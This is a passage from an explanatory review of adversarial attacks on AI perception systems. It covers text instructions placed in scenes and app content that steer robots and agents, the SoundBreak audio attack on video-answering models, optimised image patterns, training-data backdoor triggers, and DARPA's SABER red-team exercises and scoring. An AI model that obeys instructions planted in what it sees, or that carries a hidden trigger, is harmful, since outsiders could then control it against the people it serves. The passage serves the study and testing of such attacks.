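Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and to almost zero for the other two. Blanking out all text stopped every attack, but that isn't an option for a robot that has to read medicine labels or a car that has to obey a road worker's sign. The researchers didn't rewrite the notes to get round the defences, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

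A test can also overstate the danger by leaving out the camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gives the model the sign's text directly, so the paper describes its success rates as an upper bound.

### SoundBreak: attacking only the sound

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) changes only the soundtrack to attack models that answer questions about video clips. The attacker aims to make the model give any wrong answer. The same ten-second noise, repeated for longer clips, has to work on every clip and question.

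The researchers tried six objectives, separately and together. Some target the audio encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into numbers for the rest to use. Others target attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its input. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when VideoLLaMA2 answered multiple-choice questions. The last column, converted from decibels, compares the noise with the original sound:

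| Objective | Answers changed | Power of the noise relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10% | 14 times |
| Change the encoder's output | 89% | 1.5 times |
| Reduce attention to the video | 19% | 1.3 times |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56% | 0.9 times |
| Scramble attention | 17% | 1.0 times |
| Change the model's internal state at every layer | 15% | 0.9 times |
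| All six together | 96% | 4.2 times |

All seven noises were loud, but the loudest changed the fewest answers, so loudness alone doesn't explain these results. The noises had about as much power as the original sound or more, whereas one of Armory's speech tests limited the noise to a hundredth of the speech's power. The formal limit was also loose, allowing the noise to reach between 30% and 100% of the largest amplitude a recording can hold, whereas the usual limit for pictures is about 3% of the range. Hussain and colleagues stress that attacks can succeed with little distortion, but among the noises weaker than the original sound, the most effective changed 56% of answers.

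The newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, did much better. The paper gives attack success rates on them only for the first objective, which changed 5.1% and 4.4% of their answers, respectively, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This doesn't prove that they are robust, because a longer search with more clips raised the same objective's success on VideoLLaMA2 from 10% to 93%. But the encoder attack that did so well on VideoLLaMA2 barely changed the output of Qwen 3 Omni's encoder, which is a further hint of robustness.

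Hussain and colleagues call their threat model realistic because the attacker controls only the sound, perhaps through a nearby loudspeaker or a compromised microphone. Preparing one noise for all clips is also more practical than preparing one for each. But the attacker is idealised in other respects, because finding the noise requires full knowledge of the model, and noises built for one model changed only 1% to 5% of another's answers. The researchers also added every noise digitally, and they acknowledge that echo, equipment and compression might weaken the effect.

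An attacker using a loudspeaker would need a copy of the model and a noise that still works after being played aloud in the room, and people nearby would probably hear it. An attacker who had taken over the microphone could deliver the noise exactly, but could also replace the sound entirely. The test best matches an attacker who uploads a video to a service that runs a known open model.

### Are words cheaper than patterns?

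Three of these papers compare optimised patterns with written words:

| Test | Success of patterns | Success of words |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: open models, attacker has a copy | 92% | 5% to 10% |
| Chen and colleagues: commercial models, attacker can only query them | 0% | At least 47% |
| Burbano and colleagues: drone choosing a roof | 10% | 52% to 71% |

None of these comparisons is entirely fair. The words in the first row were a fixed, unrefined message in the page's text. The patterns in the second row came from older attacks built on other models. In the third row, the pattern covered 5.5% of the picture, and the pattern and the signs targeted different models. Each comparison also favours the type of attack its paper introduces.

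Even so, words are clearly easier to use for an attacker who has no copy of the model. Any model that reads well can read the same sentence, while a pattern depends on the numbers a particular model has learned. Chen and colleagues suggest that the length of the reply also matters. A classifier with K labels has only K possible outputs, but a model that writes L words or word fragments from a vocabulary of N has N^L. One of the harmful programs in the wallpaper attack was 33 fragments long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^165 possible outputs of that length. This may be why patterns could make commercial chatbots misjudge a news photograph, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found, but couldn't make them issue an exact command.

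Patterns also take more computing than written notes. The notes on the robot's table required no search, while Aichberger and colleagues needed 600 search steps to build a wallpaper for one screen, and it stopped working when the desktop icons moved. A version that tolerated such changes took 20,000 steps, and one that worked on three models took about 74,000.

A pattern is still the better choice for an attacker who has the model and also needs to fool people. Shoppers would notice an order to a robot written across a product picture, and a defense that blanks out text doesn't stop a pattern. But many agents work unwatched, and written instructions don't have to look out of place. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed instructions in the kind of content that users post in phone apps. All five agents it tested were vulnerable, and the realism of the altered screen didn't predict whether the attack worked.

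The robot tests used older models than Chen and colleagues did, so those tests can't show whether the newest models would obey a printed sign. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models resist crude instructions better than they resist refined ones. Older methods of writing instructions into a picture succeeded at most 18% of the time against the commercial models. A tester who reused those methods could easily conclude that a robot was safe when a better-worded sign would still stop it.

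## How far can simulations, staged tests and field exercises be trusted?

Most results so far come from simulations or staged tests. A simulation calculates part or all of what a sensor would record. In a staged test, researchers use real sensors and objects in conditions they have arranged. In one such test on a car park roof, they drove past stop signs with stickers on them. Very few results come from field exercises, in which a complete system and its operators do their normal job while another team tries to make the system fail.

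| | Simulation | Staged test | Field exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The tester sets every condition | The tester sets most conditions, but not the weather | The tester sets the task and the location, and little else |
| Cost of one more run | Computing time | Staff time and materials | Vehicles, crews and a test range |
| Repeatability | Exact | Close | Poor |
| Resemblance to real use | Limited to what the designers modelled | Real sensor, artificial task | Real system and task, but participants know it is a test |

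A more realistic test can be less informative. If an adversarial patch fails in a field exercise, the cause could be glare, distance, the printer or the model, and testers can't repeat the exercise with only the glare removed. In a simulation, testers can change one condition at a time, but the simulation leaves out any cause its designers didn't think of.

### Adding patterns to recorded scenes

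Armory, the testing software from DARPA's GARD programme, includes a collection called DAPRICOT that is part photograph and part simulation. Photographers placed green screens of three shapes in each of 15 scenes and captured them from three distances, three heights and three angles, taking over 1,000 pictures in total. The collection also records the natural lighting, so Armory can replace the green areas with the attacker's pattern just as it does in its simulated scenes. An attacker can therefore try thousands of patterns in the same scene without printing any, which the fixed patches in the APRICOT photographs don't allow.

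But the software added the pattern after the camera had processed each picture, so the pattern never passed through the lens, the sensor or the camera's own software. This matters because Phan and colleagues found that a pattern could succeed with one camera processor and fail with another. The test also leaves out the effects of printing, unless the tester limits the pattern to colours that a printer can produce.

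For video, Armory uses scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. A tester can run exactly the same street scene with and without the adversarial pattern, which is impossible in an outdoor test.

Computer-generated pedestrians may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, so a tester should first check how the model does on them without an attack. Armory's videos are also recordings, so a tracker's mistakes can't affect what the camera films next. The umbrella attack on drones worked because each mistake brought the drone closer to the umbrella. To reproduce that, a simulator has to run live with the drone's control software, as CARLA did with the driving programs that Wong and colleagues tested.

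### Does the simulation predict the real result?

Yuan and Zhang compared simulated and real success rates at eight combinations of distance and angle. Estimates from digitally pasted patches were off by an average of 19 percentage points. Estimates from 3D models were off by 6 points on average, but by 15 to 17 points beyond three metres. The 3D models were therefore least accurate at long range, where testers have most reason to rely on simulation because physical tests are harder to arrange.

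Shrestha and colleagues' vehicle patches also did worse in physical tests than in simulation, as did the attack that uses walking to confuse trackers, but neither comparison was conclusive.

Choosing attacks by their simulated scores can also mislead testers. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 patterns and prints only the best one. Its score is probably high partly because of errors in the simulator, so it will tend to do worse outdoors than in simulation. A pattern whose simulated score was too low never gets printed. Testers can check for both errors by also printing a few patterns with middling and poor scores.

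Even an accurate simulation may measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations. Testers also can't run a model in a simulator if they can't get access to it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) observes that many research methods don't suit Pentagon programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

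### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an attack fails in all 20 of 20 independent passes by a drone. If its true success rate is u, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 passes, u is about 14%, so an attack that works one time in eight could easily have failed every time. The limit falls slowly as the number of passes rises:

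| Independent passes, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Video seems to offer an easy way to collect more data, because a five-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 9,000 frames. But frames from one clip share the same light, route and vehicle, so their results tend to agree. If the correlation between any two frames is r, the effective number of independent frames is:

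n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 9,000 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent frames is about 10. A longer clip barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. Several short clips are much better than one long one. If the drone made ten separate 30-second flights instead, each would count as about 9.9 independent frames, for a total of about 99 from the same five minutes of video.

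The formula assumes that every pair of frames is equally correlated. In real footage, neighbouring frames are more correlated than distant ones, so a long clip that passes through varied conditions may provide more information than the formula implies. A tester can estimate r from a few trial flights.

Separate flights also aren't fully independent if they share something that affects the results. Twenty flights on one sunny afternoon provide good evidence about performance in those conditions but almost none about performance in rain. If they all use one printed patch, they can't show whether the next print will work equally well.

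Runs without the attack need as much care as runs with it. Suppose a drone loses track of a vehicle in six of ten flights with a patch and in two of ten without it. If the patch had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The tester should also mix the two kinds of flight in random order. If all the patched flights come last, the tester may blame the patch for misses caused by fading light.

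### What a test report has to include

A success rate is of little use unless readers know the conditions under which it was measured. For the camera over the shop door, these include the lighting, the time of day, the camera's height and settings, and how busy the entrance was. The test report should also name likely conditions that nobody tested, such as a wet evening when customers carry umbrellas.

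A test report should state the number of walks through the door, people and days, because these determine the number of independent runs. It can also give the number of frames, but not in place of the number of walks.

Testers should report failed attacks too, because otherwise an attack that succeeded by chance can look effective. Suppose the camera misses 10% of ordinary customers, and a tester tries 20 shirts that have no effect, with five walks each. There is an 82% chance that the camera will miss at least one of the shirts two or more times. A report on that shirt alone would give it a success rate of at least 40%. Publishing all 20 results and testing the best shirt again on new walks would correct for this.

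The 10% error rate without an attack is essential for the same reason. Ideally, the report would give this rate separately for ordinary customers and for people in plain shirts who follow the thief's route.

The last item is what the attacker needs, including money, working hours, computing time, practice visits and any inside information. A shirt designed with a week of computing on a graphics chip and a copy of the camera's software is a different threat from an umbrella, which needs no such preparation.

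### SABER: attacking whole vehicles

DARPA's current programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), has attackers target complete vehicles in field exercises. Its programme page, *SABER*, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI on the battlefield are therefore largely unknown.

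The claim is defensible if "operational" means a military system operating in combat-like conditions. In civilian life, criminals have beaten live identity checks, and researchers have made consumer drones crash into umbrellas. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says more mildly that demonstrations have mostly taken place in the laboratory, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model.

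The solicitation for Bastian's programme treats published results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single method, such as a patch. But a real enemy could combine methods, and laboratory tests of patches don't show how much a combination could achieve.

SABER's attackers can combine physical objects, attacks designed for AI models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare (using radio, light or other emissions to disrupt sensors). For example, an intruder might tamper with the training data so that a model does badly in one type of terrain but still passes its tests elsewhere. The attack has to work through the AI, so breaking into a vehicle and turning its wheels directly is against the rules.

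Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the computers that train the model.

The programme has two exercises:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
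| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Attackers' aim | Reduce its average speed | Make more missions fail |

Average speed is easy to measure but incomplete. An attack that sent the vehicle the wrong way at full speed might hardly lower it.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), attackers will face several sensors at once, and the tests will account for the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle. Organisers will also vary how much the attackers know, from full knowledge of the model to "hidden-box" access, which is presumably less than the ability to query it. Under the solicitation, nobody will receive the model's weights before an attack. If that rule holds, attackers who want full knowledge will have to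 steal it, so the exercise would also test how well the model is kept secret.

### How SABER keeps score

Bastian's team plans to spend four months on preparation, nine on the ground vehicle, nine on the drone and two on finishing up. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each. In the first, the attackers use only existing tools, which gives a baseline score. The targets for the next three are 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline.

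The score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), is:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights θ set how much each part matters and, according to Bastian's slides for bidders, add up to one. A higher score means a better attack.

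Putting the attacker's costs into the score is an improvement on GARD's two main scores, which ignored them. But the formula can produce odd results. Here are three made-up cases in which all three weights are equal:

| Case | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack halves the vehicle's speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| The same attack, twice as fast to prepare and half as expensive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
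| The attackers stay at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Doing nothing scores better than halving the vehicle's speed, because with equal weights an attack beats doing nothing only if 1 − P is greater than T + C. The second case also passes the final target of a 40% improvement, although the vehicle is no slower than before. A cheaper attack does benefit an enemy, but readers would need to see P, T and C separately to know what had improved. The weights may also change between the two exercises, in which case the scores for the ground vehicle and the drone won't be comparable.

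Small improvements will also be hard to detect. Suppose the drones complete every mission when nobody attacks and half of their missions under the baseline attack. If time and cost stay as in the first case, a 10% higher score means mission success has fallen from 50% to 39%. The team would need more than 300 missions in each experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, which is a lot for one week.

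Bastian's slides argue that lessons from the two vehicles should apply to new systems, because one drives, the other flies, and they differ in sensors, lighting and movement. These differences make them a sensible pair to start with, but two vehicles are a very small sample of what armies use.

### Progress by late 2026

HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), a contract database record, shows that DARPA received 51 bids and gave the defence company BAE Systems a contract worth up to $3.9 million, running from February 2026 to January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Kitware also promises ways to protect systems, although DARPA says in its FAQ that it isn't interested in defensive work for SABER.

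If the schedule started with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so SABER has not yet shown whether laboratory attacks work in the field.

### What secrecy costs

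Outsiders may not learn much even after the exercises end. Participants need a SECRET clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Even the guide to what is classified went only to eligible organisations that asked for it.

This is reasonable because a detailed account of how to stop a particular army vehicle would help attackers, and the army might take years to fix the weakness.

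But secrecy also means that the evidence that could settle the argument about idealised attacks isn't public. The results that could confirm or contradict the laboratory successes in academic papers will stay classified. If DARPA releases only some results, readers won't know whether it chose the reassuring ones. Makers of civilian delivery robots and self-driving cars, which use many of the same types of sensor, won't learn from the exercises either. Universities also lose out, since researchers who aren't US citizens can't join the classified work.

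DARPA could publish the number of runs, the range of weather and how closely simulations predicted the field results without identifying the vehicle or the attack. Those facts would give an enemy little help. Classification isn't the only obstacle, since GARD was far more open and its defences' scores never became public either.

### What official documents require

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity. The main binding text here is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Jamison (2026) reports that the department, now called the War Department, has since added a manual on cyber testing during development, in *War Department Issues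 Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

A January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to evaluate whether they have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The passage quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many runs to make.

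The duty also came before the means to carry it out. More than two years later, according to Bastian's slides, the Pentagon had no test ground for AI attack teams, no adequate tools and no proper guidelines for certifying such teams.

The advisory guidebooks include the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion on autonomous systems, which the department completed that September (Department of Defense, 2025).

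An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model fail only when the trigger appears. Nobody can test every possible trigger, so the National Academies advise the US Air Force to have testers plant one themselves, use it to make the model fail, and check whether the system's monitoring software detects the failure.

NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy gives testers common names for attacks and defences, which helps them write threat models others can understand, but it sets no pass mark.

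Article 15 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, legally requires providers to ensure that high-risk AI systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against specific attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025.

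The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover SABER's vehicles. A shop camera that only counts people would probably not qualify as high-risk. Software that only confirms that users are who they claim to be is outside the Act's high-risk category for biometric identification, even though criminals have attacked this kind of check. For the systems it covers, the article doesn't specify whether a simulation is enough or whether testers must print the patch and carry it past the camera.
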